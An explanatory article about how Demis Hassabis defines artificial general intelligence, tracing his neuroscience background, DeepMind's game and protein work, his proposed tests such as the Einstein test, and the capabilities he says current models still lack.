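# Demis Hassabis on what AGI is and when it will arrive

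## Hassabis, DeepMind and the aim to "solve intelligence"

Sir Demis Hassabis (born 1976) is a British artificial intelligence researcher and entrepreneur. In 2010 he founded the London company DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in January 2014, and Hassabis remained its chief executive until August 2026. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Before founding DeepMind, he reached master standard at chess at 13, helped design the video game *Theme Park* at 17, studied computer science at Cambridge, ran a games studio and then took a doctorate in neuroscience.

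By his own account, Hassabis was pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) through most of this. AGI is, roughly, a machine with the whole range of abilities of a human mind, unlike a chess program, which has only one. The leading AI companies now pursue it through foundation models, which are large models, such as Google's Gemini, that learn from broad collections of text, images and other data and can then take on many different tasks. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis had no doubt that these models would form the backbone of any AGI, but he left open whether making them larger would be enough.

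On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, presented the change as a way to free Hassabis for the larger questions about AGI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over the unit and the development of Gemini. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

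The news coverage was less calm. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, pointed out that Google's next flagship model was months late and that several senior researchers had left, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% that day. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the change was smaller than it looked because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day. Hassabis's own message supports that reading, since he wrote that Kavukcuoglu and his team leads had been running Gemini "for a while". Either way, since August Hassabis has spoken about AGI as an adviser who sees the models up close but is no longer responsible for releasing them.

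### The two-step plan

The business plan that Hassabis took to investors in 2010 was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He explained what he had meant in a May 2026 conversation with Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school in June.

"Solving intelligence" meant building AGI. Ideally, the work would also explain what intelligence is, and the finished system might help people understand their own minds, including consciousness, creativity and dreaming. This scientific ambition is probably partly why Hassabis measures AGI against the human brain rather than by the share of paid work a machine could do.

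"Everything else" meant science and medicine. Physics had been Hassabis's favourite subject at school, and he wanted to know what time is and what reality is made of. But there were too many such questions for one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help the best experts in every field to work faster. The plan depended on building a system that learned in a general enough way for people to apply it almost anywhere. By 2026 he had widened the second step to include productivity and much else, though science and medicine remained the part he worked on himself.

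Hassabis recalled that investors were "quite confused". DeepMind started with a couple of million dollars, and its founders drew no salary. They expected the project to take about twenty years.

### What he took from neuroscience

Hassabis closed his games studio in 2005 and went to University College London to study the brain, with AGI in mind. In an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He wanted the brain's algorithms, such as how it gets from seeing an image to having a concept like "city", which no machine-learning method of the time did well. He had no interest in copying neurons and synapses into silicon, an approach he thought was at least 50 years away from AGI.

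His own experiments dealt with memory and imagination. The best known is a study of amnesia with his supervisor, Eleanor Maguire, and two others. Neuroscientists already knew that people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, have trouble remembering events in their lives. *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether such people can still imagine events that never happened.

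They tested five men with amnesia and damage to both hippocampi, and ten healthy men matched to them by age, education and IQ. Each participant heard ten short cues. Seven described ordinary settings, such as lying on a tropical beach or visiting a museum, and three concerned the participant's own future, such as a possible event next weekend. For each cue, the participant had to invent a scene, not recount a real memory, and describe it in as much detail as he could. The researchers scored the richness of each description from 0 to 60.

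The patients averaged 27.5 and the controls 45.1. The most telling difference was in the spatial coherence of the scenes. When asked afterwards which statements fitted what they had imagined, the controls tended to choose ones about seeing a whole scene, while the patients chose ones about separate images. The patients averaged 0.1 on the resulting index of spatial coherence, and the controls averaged 3.7. The patients' difficulty did not seem to be merely a lack of details to imagine with, since one of them did no better when the researchers gave him photographs, a sound and a smell. Hassabis and his co-authors concluded that the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting into which the brain binds the parts of an experience, whether remembered or imagined.

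The paper's title overstates its findings. All five patients produced some relevant description, and one performed normally, perhaps because some of his hippocampus still worked. The main scorer also knew who was a patient, and a second scorer, who did not, checked only two of the fifteen participants. But later work has mostly supported the result. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) reports a replication in seven new patients and similar findings from other groups. The other groups' findings are stronger evidence because Maguire was also an author of the original paper. The 2014 paper also describes exceptions among people whose hippocampal damage dates from early in life, who can often still construct scenes, though with effort and perhaps by relying on general knowledge.

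The finding was relevant to building AGI because of what it suggested about planning. If remembering and imagining both involve assembling a scene from parts, then memory is more than a store of recordings, and the same machinery could let a mind try out a situation before acting in it. Hassabis later developed this into the idea of a simulation engine in the brain, which imagines possible events to help with planning.

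Memory replay ties DeepMind's software to the hippocampus more closely than this shared outlook does. In 2016 Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland updated a theory that intelligent agents need two learning systems, one that slowly builds up structured knowledge and one that quickly stores particular experiences. In mammals the hippocampus does the fast learning and replays its memories. DeepMind's game-playing program similarly stored stretches of play and learned from them again later. According to R&D World, this got more out of each game and kept any one run of experience from dominating what the program learned. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argued more generally that a better understanding of brains could be vital to building intelligent machines, and regretted that neuroscience and AI had drifted apart.

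### Atari, Go and proteins

DeepMind started with games. A game is self-contained, a program can play it any number of times at no risk, and the score gives the program a clear objective. This suited reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Hassabis told Levin that in 2010 researchers had used the technique mostly on toy problems, such as small grid worlds, and that it was unclear whether it would work on anything bigger.

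The first target was Pong, the simplest of the 1970s Atari games. DeepMind's program, DQN, received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. It had no access to the position or speed of the ball, which the built-in opponent could use. For some months it lost every game 21–0, and Hassabis began to wonder whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, and gradually progressed to winning whole games. According to a University of Cambridge report on a lecture Hassabis gave in 2025, DeepMind's learning systems went on to master Atari's catalogue. DQN combined deep learning, which finds patterns in the raw pixels, with reinforcement learning, which uses those patterns to decide what to do. The Atari work was meant to show that a program could go from raw perception to skilled action without a programmer telling it how the game works.

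Go tested something closer to intuition. Hassabis was a student in 1997 when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and he was more impressed by Kasparov, who could also speak several languages and drive a car. Deep Blue combined rules of thumb written by people with a brute-force search through possible moves. That approach had never worked for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions and no simple way to calculate who is ahead. DeepMind reasoned that beating a Go champion would require a different kind of method, which might therefore be useful elsewhere.

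In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) described how DeepMind's program AlphaGo worked. A neural network first learned from human games which moves are plausible. The program then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and strengthened the strategies that won. During a match, it searched only the most promising lines of play and chose the move most likely to lead to a win. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the commentators but turned out to be decisive about a hundred moves later. Hassabis took this as the sign he had been waiting for that AI could come up with something new.

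DeepMind then removed the human examples. AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random play, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from nothing but their rules. AlphaZero overtook the best specialised chess programs within hours. This is the best evidence for general learning from DeepMind's years of work on games, since one method mastered several games with no human play to copy. The generality is still narrow, because in all these games both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and there is no dispute about who won.

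DeepMind began working on proteins as soon as its team returned from Seoul. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had tried for fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. An average protein could in principle take around 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and finding the right one by experiment could take years. Hassabis had first heard about the problem from a fellow student at Cambridge who kept bringing it up in the pub.

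Hassabis thought predicting protein structures was a problem like Go. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) described the same approach to both, which was to learn a model of the problem from data or simulation, then use it to guide a search towards a clear objective. For proteins, the data were about 170,000 known structures, which many experts thought were far too few. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a competition in which teams predict structures that only the organisers can check. Its average error was less than the width of an atom, and the organisers declared the problem solved. DeepMind later predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins and released them for free. About three million researchers have used them.

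AlphaFold is the best argument for the second half of the 2010 plan, to solve "everything else", but it is weaker evidence about general learning than AlphaZero. DeepMind built knowledge of evolution and physics into its design. The program refines a prediction over several rounds, which is only loosely like searching through moves in Go. Hassabis calls it a specialised hybrid. DeepMind reused its way of attacking problems, and the people who knew how to use it, when it moved from Go to proteins, but no single system could do both. It had started to solve "everything else" without having solved intelligence, and in March 2026 Hassabis wrote that the largest scientific problems would still need general systems that can find connections between subjects.

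### The path he would have preferred

AlphaFold also shaped his idea of how AGI should have been developed. He told Levin that, ideally, he would have built it in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries run together. The best minds would have criticised one another's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. AGI would have arrived "maybe 10 years later", but the laboratory could have produced specialised tools for the public along the way, including more AlphaFolds and cures for diseases.

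The scientific method was central to Hassabis's approach. Talking to Manyika, he contrasted it with a "hacker mentality" of building first and asking questions afterwards. He acknowledged that this mentality has its place and makes for fast progress. But for something as consequential as AGI, he wanted rigorous tests, careful claims, and research into what the systems can do and where they are dangerous, so that developers could set limits. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalled that Hassabis had already warned him against "moving fast and breaking things" in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

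Chatbots ended any chance of the slower path. Hassabis says the one real scientific surprise for him in the past fifteen years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, work for language. DeepMind's programs had learned by acting in games and simulations, but a model could learn language from the internet without acting in the world at all. Hassabis suspects that models get some contact with reality through the people who rate their answers, since those people's judgments reflect the world they live in. Companies now had a product they could improve with money and engineering. The result, he told Levin, was perhaps the most ferocious competition ever in the technology industry, with a race between the United States and China on top of it.

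He describes the labs' position as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by breaking ranks even though all would do better by cooperating. A lab that takes longer to make a model safe falls behind one that just releases it. This explains why the slower path failed, but it also gives reason to doubt that it was ever open. A single CERN for AI would have needed every capable company and country to join and stay, and each would have had the same reason to leave. DeepMind was itself a company with investors, and from 2014 it belonged to one of the largest technology firms in the world. Hassabis was also a willing competitor. In his August 2026 message giving up daily management, he listed the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users among the achievements staff should be proud of.

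## What Hassabis means by AGI

Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". When he gave this definition at Davos in January 2026, he added, "and I mean all". In that interview, published in full in Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he explained that "all" includes the rarest things people have done. An AGI would have to be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, and create a new kind of art, as Picasso and Mozart did. Hassabis considers it a lesser feat to solve a problem that someone else has posed, and he included even AlphaFold's work on proteins in that category.

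### The brain as the only proof

Hassabis starts from the human brain because it is the only known evidence that general intelligence is possible. He made this argument at Google's developer conference in May 2025, in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, and again a year later in *Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Big Breakthrough, 2050 and More!* (2026). The brain evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people have used it to build science and modern civilisation, so he reasons that it must be very general. He therefore thinks we won't know that a machine is generally intelligent until it has the brain's capabilities.

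This is a good argument about evidence, but it doesn't quite support a definition. The brain shows that one kind of general intelligence is possible, but not whether there are others with a different range. Many people would call a machine general if it could learn any subject as well as a good student, even if it could never write music like Mozart's. Hassabis gave Kantrowitz a looser account that might include such a machine. He said that by "general" he means general learning, the ability to pick up new knowledge in any domain.

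Hassabis compares machines with the brain's architecture, the basic design that all human brains share, rather than with any one person. No single person has matched Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie, but all three had brains of the same design. He suggested the term "typical human intelligence" for a machine that could do what 90% of people can do. He considers that a very important milestone for the economy, but not AGI. Comparing a machine with the brain's architecture is a little unfair to the machine, because it took billions of brains, each with its own upbringing, to produce one Einstein. It is unclear how many copies or training runs of an AI system should count as one attempt.

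Kantrowitz suggested that a system able to do all this would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have come up with such theories. He reserves superintelligence for things no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. But Kantrowitz had a point, because a single system with the talents of Einstein, Mozart and Curie would be far more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived, even if it were only at a human level in each field. Hassabis's AGI is therefore much closer to superintelligence than the usual phrase "human-level AI" suggests.

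Hassabis does not want to copy everything about the brain. In May 2025 he said that an AGI would need to understand emotions, but that giving it anything like its own emotions would be a design decision, and perhaps a bad one. He also does not seem to require consciousness, since the system he hopes to compare with the human mind could be intelligent without being conscious.

### Whether the definition has changed

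According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, "My definition of AGI has never changed." His earlier statements mostly support this, at least back to 2023. In a July 2023 interview with The Verge, *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle* (2023), he recalled that DeepMind's agreement with Google had included research into general AI, which he described as a system that "basically has all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". In January 2025 he used almost the same wording as at Davos in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, and said that his view had been consistent.

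Later versions of his definition also match. In his 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote of "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". That October, Kanchwala (2026) reported the definition as the full range of human cognitive abilities in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

The 2023 version was slightly softer, since Hassabis said "basically" and spoke of "a wide range of cognitive tasks". That is probably just a difference of emphasis, but his remarks on physical skill are harder to explain that way. At Davos he said he would "add in" physical intelligence, and pointed to the elite athletes walking around the town. The 2023 wording doesn't require an AGI to play sport. He had come close to the Davos position in May 2025, when he said that an AGI would have to understand the physical world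 and make robots work, though understanding the physical world is different from having physical skill. A requirement for physical skill doesn't seem to have become a fixed part of his definition, since it appears in neither his 2026 essay nor Kanchwala's report.

The tests he attaches to the definition have changed more.

### Months to find a flaw

One of these tests is for consistency. In May 2025 Hassabis said that anyone could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a school maths problem it gets wrong or a simple game it can't play. For a system to count as AGI, he said, finding such a flaw should take a team of experts a couple of months.

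He described a bigger version in July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Testers would first run the system through tens of thousands of tasks that people can do. Then a few hundred of the world's best experts, people on the level of the mathematician Terence Tao, would have a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. If they found none, Hassabis would be fairly confident that the system was general.

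This test would be harder for developers to game than an ordinary benchmark, because they couldn't know in advance what the experts would try. The time experts need to find a flaw, from minutes to months, also gives a rough measure of progress. But the word "obvious" is a problem, because a few hundred experts with two months would certainly find gaps in any person's abilities. Fridman objected that experts would soon take the system's successes for granted and focus on its one mistake, and that people have obvious limits too. Hassabis replied by describing the great achievements he would also look for, but that doesn't settle which flaws would disqualify a system.

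His own examples suggest that only failures at easy things should count as flaws, but he has also set a higher standard. In The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), a transcript from that September, he called it "nonsense" to describe current models as "PhD intelligences", because they reach that level only in some areas. He said a general intelligence should perform at PhD level across the board. By that standard, being weak at graduate-level chemistry would be a flaw, and most people with PhDs wouldn't meet it.

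### The Einstein test

A system could be consistent and still never have an original idea. Hassabis would test for originality with the Einstein test, which involves training a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries, then seeing whether it could make the discovery itself. The test became widely known in February 2026, but Hassabis had been describing it since at least January 2025, when he asked Kantrowitz whether a system could come up with relativity, as Einstein did, "with the information that he had". Hassabis said then that inventing hypotheses had always been one of his benchmarks for AGI. Perrigo (2025) reported a similar test that April in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*. Later versions of the test specify a cut-off year for the training data, but the year varies.

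| Date | What the system may learn from | What it must discover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | What Einstein had | Relativity | Kantrowitz |
| April 2025 | What Einstein had | General relativity | Perrigo |
| July 2025 | Everything up to 1900 | Special and general relativity | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| September 2025 | Knowledge up to 1901 | Special relativity | The Singju Post |
| February 2026 | Knowledge up to 1911 | General relativity | Asia Business Daily |
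| May 2026 | Knowledge up to 1901 | Special relativity | *Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Big Breakthrough, 2050 and More!* |

Special relativity (1905) deals with space, time and motion, and general relativity (1915) extends it to gravity. So the 1901 and 1911 versions are both genuine, and they require different discoveries. Asia Business Daily reported that he proposed the February version at the summit in New Delhi, but Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026) places it in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February, held as part of the same summit.

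程 (2026) gives another version in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. It dates the proposal to February 2026, sets the cut-off at 1901, and requires the system to reproduce all of Einstein's great papers of 1905, including those on the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion. This version seems to combine the others and add some details. When Hassabis used the 1901 cut-off in September 2025 and May 2026, he asked only for special relativity.

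The cut-off year affects how hard the test is. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, which was his starting point for general relativity. A system trained on everything up to 1911 could read both ideas, while one trained only on material up to 1900 would have to come up with them itself.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a paper from Hassabis's own lab, uses general relativity as a case study to argue that language models have no mechanism for generating new explanatory hypotheses. But Zahavy concedes that a model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*. A model with a 1911 cut-off would already have some of those assumptions, so the earlier cut-offs are better tests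 of invention.

Hassabis has also been inconsistent about what passing the test would prove. In September 2025 he said it would mean that "perhaps we're nearing an AGI". In February 2026, Asia Business Daily quoted him as saying "that would be AGI". The standard he gave Fridman in July 2025 is easier to defend. He wanted to see several such feats in different fields, such as inventing a game as deep and beautiful as Go, and then a separate check for weaknesses. One discovery doesn't show that a system is consistent, and a system that derived relativity might still make mistakes in simple counting.

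A failure would be hard to interpret because almost no human would pass. Other physicists could read most of what Einstein read and did not come up with general relativity. The test still fits Hassabis's standard, which is the best that human brains have done, but failing it would show only that a system was no better than nearly every physicist of 1915.

The test would also be difficult to run cleanly. The builders would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, including misdated scans and modern introductions to old books. Turning a raw model into a useful assistant usually involves examples and ratings from people alive today, who could pass on modern ideas without meaning to. Even the question might give too much away, because asking a system to reconcile Newton's gravity with special relativity already points it toward the answer.

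Limiting a model to text from before 1911 would also give it far less to learn from than leading models have. It might fail for that reason, even if the same design could invent things when given more data. The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried the experiment with a model limited to historical texts. Some of its answers came close to the right physics, but Hla attributed this to matching what sounded plausible, without real physical intuition. His result is a useful warning that a nearly correct answer may not show understanding, but it is much weaker evidence about what a leading lab's largest models could do if there were enough old text to train one.

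### Three hard cases

Hassabis would not count a system as AGI if it proved famous theorems but failed simple tasks. In July 2025 he told Fridman that AI might eventually solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He thought it would be much harder for AI to come up with a question that Tao would find deep. At Davos he was also unimpressed by AI solutions to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *The Future of Intelligence*, Hannah Fry asked him why models that win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still make basic mistakes, and he called this one of the key things to fix before AGI.

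Hassabis's argument about simple mistakes is stronger than his argument about theorems. Solving a problem and inventing something can overlap, because a hard proof can require entirely new concepts. Einstein was also working on a known problem when he developed general relativity, since Newton's theory of gravity did not fit with special relativity. If general relativity counts as invention, some proofs probably should too.

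A system with "typical human intelligence", which equalled an ordinary adult in everything but never invented anything, would not be AGI either. It could still do many jobs, and it might come close to meeting OpenAI's definition, which Perrigo gives as technology that can do most economically valuable tasks better than humans. Much of what people expect from AGI, including the disruption to work, could therefore happen before Hassabis would say AGI had arrived.

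Hassabis's definition is least clear on whether a system with no physical skill could count as AGI. The word "cognitive" suggests that it could, but the Davos remark suggests that it couldn't. A physicist who becomes paralysed is still generally intelligent, which seems a good reason to leave physical skill out. But controlling a body is a large part of what the brain does, so Hassabis's argument from the brain's architecture supports including it. Some definitions avoid the problem. Benjamin Larsen, who leads a council on AGI at the World Economic Forum, said its working definition covers cognitive tasks "in a range of digital settings".

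### Whether AGI is already here

Some of Hassabis's colleagues define AGI by levels instead of a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), written by a DeepMind group that included his co-founder Shane Legg, rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. It does not require physical ability. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" AGI is in the top 10%, and a "Virtuoso" AGI is in the top 1%. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

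In 2023 the group placed ChatGPT on the "Emerging" rung, and thought "Competent" came closest to what many people meant by AGI. Hassabis's standard is far higher. Einstein and Mozart were well beyond the top 1%, so his AGI would belong somewhere between "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". The ladder is better for tracking progress, and it makes people less likely to misunderstand each other when they argue about whether AGI has arrived. But it lets a company say it has built a kind of AGI when its system is no better than a beginner.

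According to Kantrowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him in late 2025 that AGI was under-defined, and that he wished everyone could agree that we had already passed it and were on the way to superintelligence. When Kantrowitz put this to Hassabis at Davos, Hassabis replied, "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not." He said that AGI had always had a scientific definition and that nobody should turn it into a marketing term for commercial gain. He also thought it telling that OpenAI was planning to put advertisements in ChatGPT, since it would have little reason to bother if AGI was close.

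Hassabis is right that he has meant roughly the same thing by AGI for years, but the field has not, as Altman says. Hassabis practically admitted this in May 2025, when he said it was important for the field to agree on a definition and offered to help. He also had a stake in the definition, because he ran OpenAI's direct competitor at the time and a high bar for AGI made OpenAI's claims look premature. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the bar wrong.

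Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of the data company Databricks, has made the opposite complaint, that people keep raising the standard for AGI as AI gets closer to meeting it. This is mostly unfair to Hassabis. He was already asking for all human cognitive capabilities in 2023, and before Altman talked of having passed AGI, Hassabis had said that proving famous theorems would not be enough. The complaint is fairer when applied to physical intelligence, a requirement Hassabis added at Davos. His tests have become harder in some ways and easier in others. The search for flaws grew from a team of experts to a few hundred experts, while the 1911 version of the Einstein test is easier than the one from July 2025.

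By September 2026 others in the industry were saying outright that AGI had arrived. 程 reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declared that humanity had entered the age of AGI when he launched the company's GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. The report gives his words in Chinese and mentions no test that the model had passed, so it is hard to know how much he was claiming. His claim could be true under OpenAI's economic definition of AGI but not under Hassabis's.

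Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked on a podcast how many years away AGI was, and said he thought it was here now. He added that thousands of AI agents still had zero chance of building a company like Nvidia by themselves. That would rule out AGI by Hassabis's definition, because human brains have already built such a company.

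## The capabilities he says are still missing

Hassabis argues that AGI has not arrived because today's systems lack certain capabilities, though his list of them has changed. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that the missing capabilities were reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses. By September he was also stressing continual learning, according to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*. At Davos in January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI would need continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He also thought that world models, which let a system predict how its surroundings will behave, would be essential.

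He now lists "long-term reasoning" where he used to list plain "reasoning", probably because models that write out their working before they answer improved so much during 2025. He now mentions invention less in his lists of research problems than in his definition of AGI and the Einstein test. In October 2026, when he cut his forecast to two to three years, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome.

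### Consistency

Hassabis says current models lack consistency. He calls them "jagged intelligences" because their performance varies across tasks and across different wordings of the same task. In a 2026 podcast appearance covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said they can be amazing when a question is worded one way and then "fail at quite elementary things" when it is worded another way. The standard example is a model that wins an Olympiad medal but gets a school maths problem wrong. He rejected the phrase "PhD intelligences" for the same reason.

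People find this odd because human abilities build on each other, so someone who has mastered calculus can almost certainly count. A language model is trained on a huge amount of text and then on tasks that a program can mark, and its skill at each task depends on how much relevant training it had. It also processes text in tokens, which are often several letters long, so counting the letters in a word can be harder for it than answering a degree-level question that thousands of textbooks discuss.

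Inconsistency matters most in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody catches its mistakes, it will finish a hundred-step task without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%.

The gap was still on Hassabis's list in 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a small example. Asked about the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, Anthropic's model Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A mathematician working with Claude produced such a proof. Human forecasters also did badly, and a week before the announcement they still expected a proof around 2035. Claude misjudged the odds and was overconfident, which is different from failing at school maths.

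### Reasoning and planning

Hierarchical planning means breaking a distant goal into sub-goals and steps, and revising them along the way. Hassabis's example at Davos was a person who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years. He said current systems could make short-term plans on a single timescale, but not plans like that.

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. Writing out its working first lets it try an approach, detect a mistake and go back. Developers can also run the model as an agent, which repeatedly takes an action, such as running code, and uses the result to choose the next one. This is a kind of planning, but the plan is usually just more text for the model to read, and the model can drift from the goal. AlphaGo planned more systematically. It could search ahead through possible moves because the rules of Go specify exactly what each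 move does, whereas no such rules exist for predicting the results of career decisions.

By late 2026, AI could take part in very large projects if the work was checkable. The Riemann proof first appeared as 17 million lines of code that all had to fit together, but a person helped direct the work. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026), citing *Quanta Magazine*, writes that the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, while most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

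Progress looks much slower on tasks whose results are hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their CRUX project gives agents long, messy tasks, including original AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers the agents wrote.

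Training probably explains part of the gap. If a program can mark the answers, a developer can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reinforce whatever worked. A program can't mark a research paper this way. The CRUX result is the most direct 2026 evidence on this item, and it supports Hassabis. But it is an early result, and Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat the test with better models. Reviewers also reject plenty of papers by people, so it would help to know how human researchers would have done on the same assignment.

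### Continual learning and memory

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. When training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights and gives everyone the same version, so conversations with users don't change them.

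Developers have good reasons to freeze them. Training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that learned from every conversation could also learn falsehoods, or reveal one user's secrets to another. And the safety tests its developer ran before release would no longer apply to the model people were using.

The usual substitute is the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. If a user pastes in a manual, the model can answer questions about it. But its weights don't change, so it has to read the manual again in the next conversation. A longer window fits more manuals but doesn't make the model more expert. The distinction between using context and learning isn't perfectly sharp, because a model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its context and apply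 it immediately, though it doesn't retain the pattern for later conversations.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that context windows should work more like the brain and store only what matters. He also wants learning that "actually changes the model over time", and said that nobody had solved this yet. Google had just released Personal Intelligence, which lets its assistant draw on a user's own data, and he called it "baby steps".

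The two-system theory from neuroscience that Hassabis helped update in 2016 partly explains the gap. Today's models have something like the theory's slow learning system in training, and a temporary version of its fast one in the context window, but they mostly lack the transfer from the fast system to the slow one. Hassabis pointed to AlphaZero as DeepMind's best earlier work on the problem, because it kept learning from its own games. But those games had a clear result, and most conversations don't.

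Files can make up for some of this. When an agent proves an intermediate result and saves it, a later session can use that result even though the model doesn't remember proving it. This helps a lot in mathematics and programming, but less with skills that are hard to write down, such as knowing which approaches a particular research group has learned to distrust. In the podcast that The Decoder covered, Hassabis still listed continual learning among the major advances AGI needed, so he evidently did not think that larger context windows and better notes had solved it.

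### World models

Hassabis wants world models mainly for planning. A robot that can predict the results of its actions can simulate several ways of doing a job and choose one before it moves. This is close to the simulation engine he proposed for the brain.

At Davos he offered Veo, Google's video generator, as an early version. To produce ten or twenty seconds of realistic video, a model must have learned something about how liquids flow and objects move. Hassabis admitted that the physics was not completely accurate, only good enough to look right to the human eye. That is a weak standard for planning, because a glass can fall convincingly in a video and still land in the wrong place. A robot also needs to predict the results of different actions, and a model can make good videos without predicting those results reliably.

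He has also had to revise his view of how much a system can learn without seeing the world. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that true intelligence would require an understanding of space and time, but that language alone had gone further than he might have thought possible. AI's mathematical results in 2026 took it further still, but they barely test physical understanding, since a proof involves no liquids or falling glasses. In January 2026 Hassabis said robotics was "still way off" what people can do with their bodies.

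### Solving a problem and posing one

In the same interview with Perrigo, Hassabis said that existing AI was missing "hypothesis generation". He said he was "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, but he doubted that it could come up with equally interesting conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved.

To pose a conjecture, a system has to choose the problem itself rather than solve one that someone else has chosen. A computer can easily produce millions of unproved statements, but nearly all of them will be false, trivial or uninteresting. A great conjecture is plausible, resists proof for a long time, and would explain a lot if it were true. Hassabis's model for this at Davos was Srinivasa Ramanujan, who filled notebooks with formulas that other mathematicians spent decades proving.

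His prediction about the prizes came true within a year and a half. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, who called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

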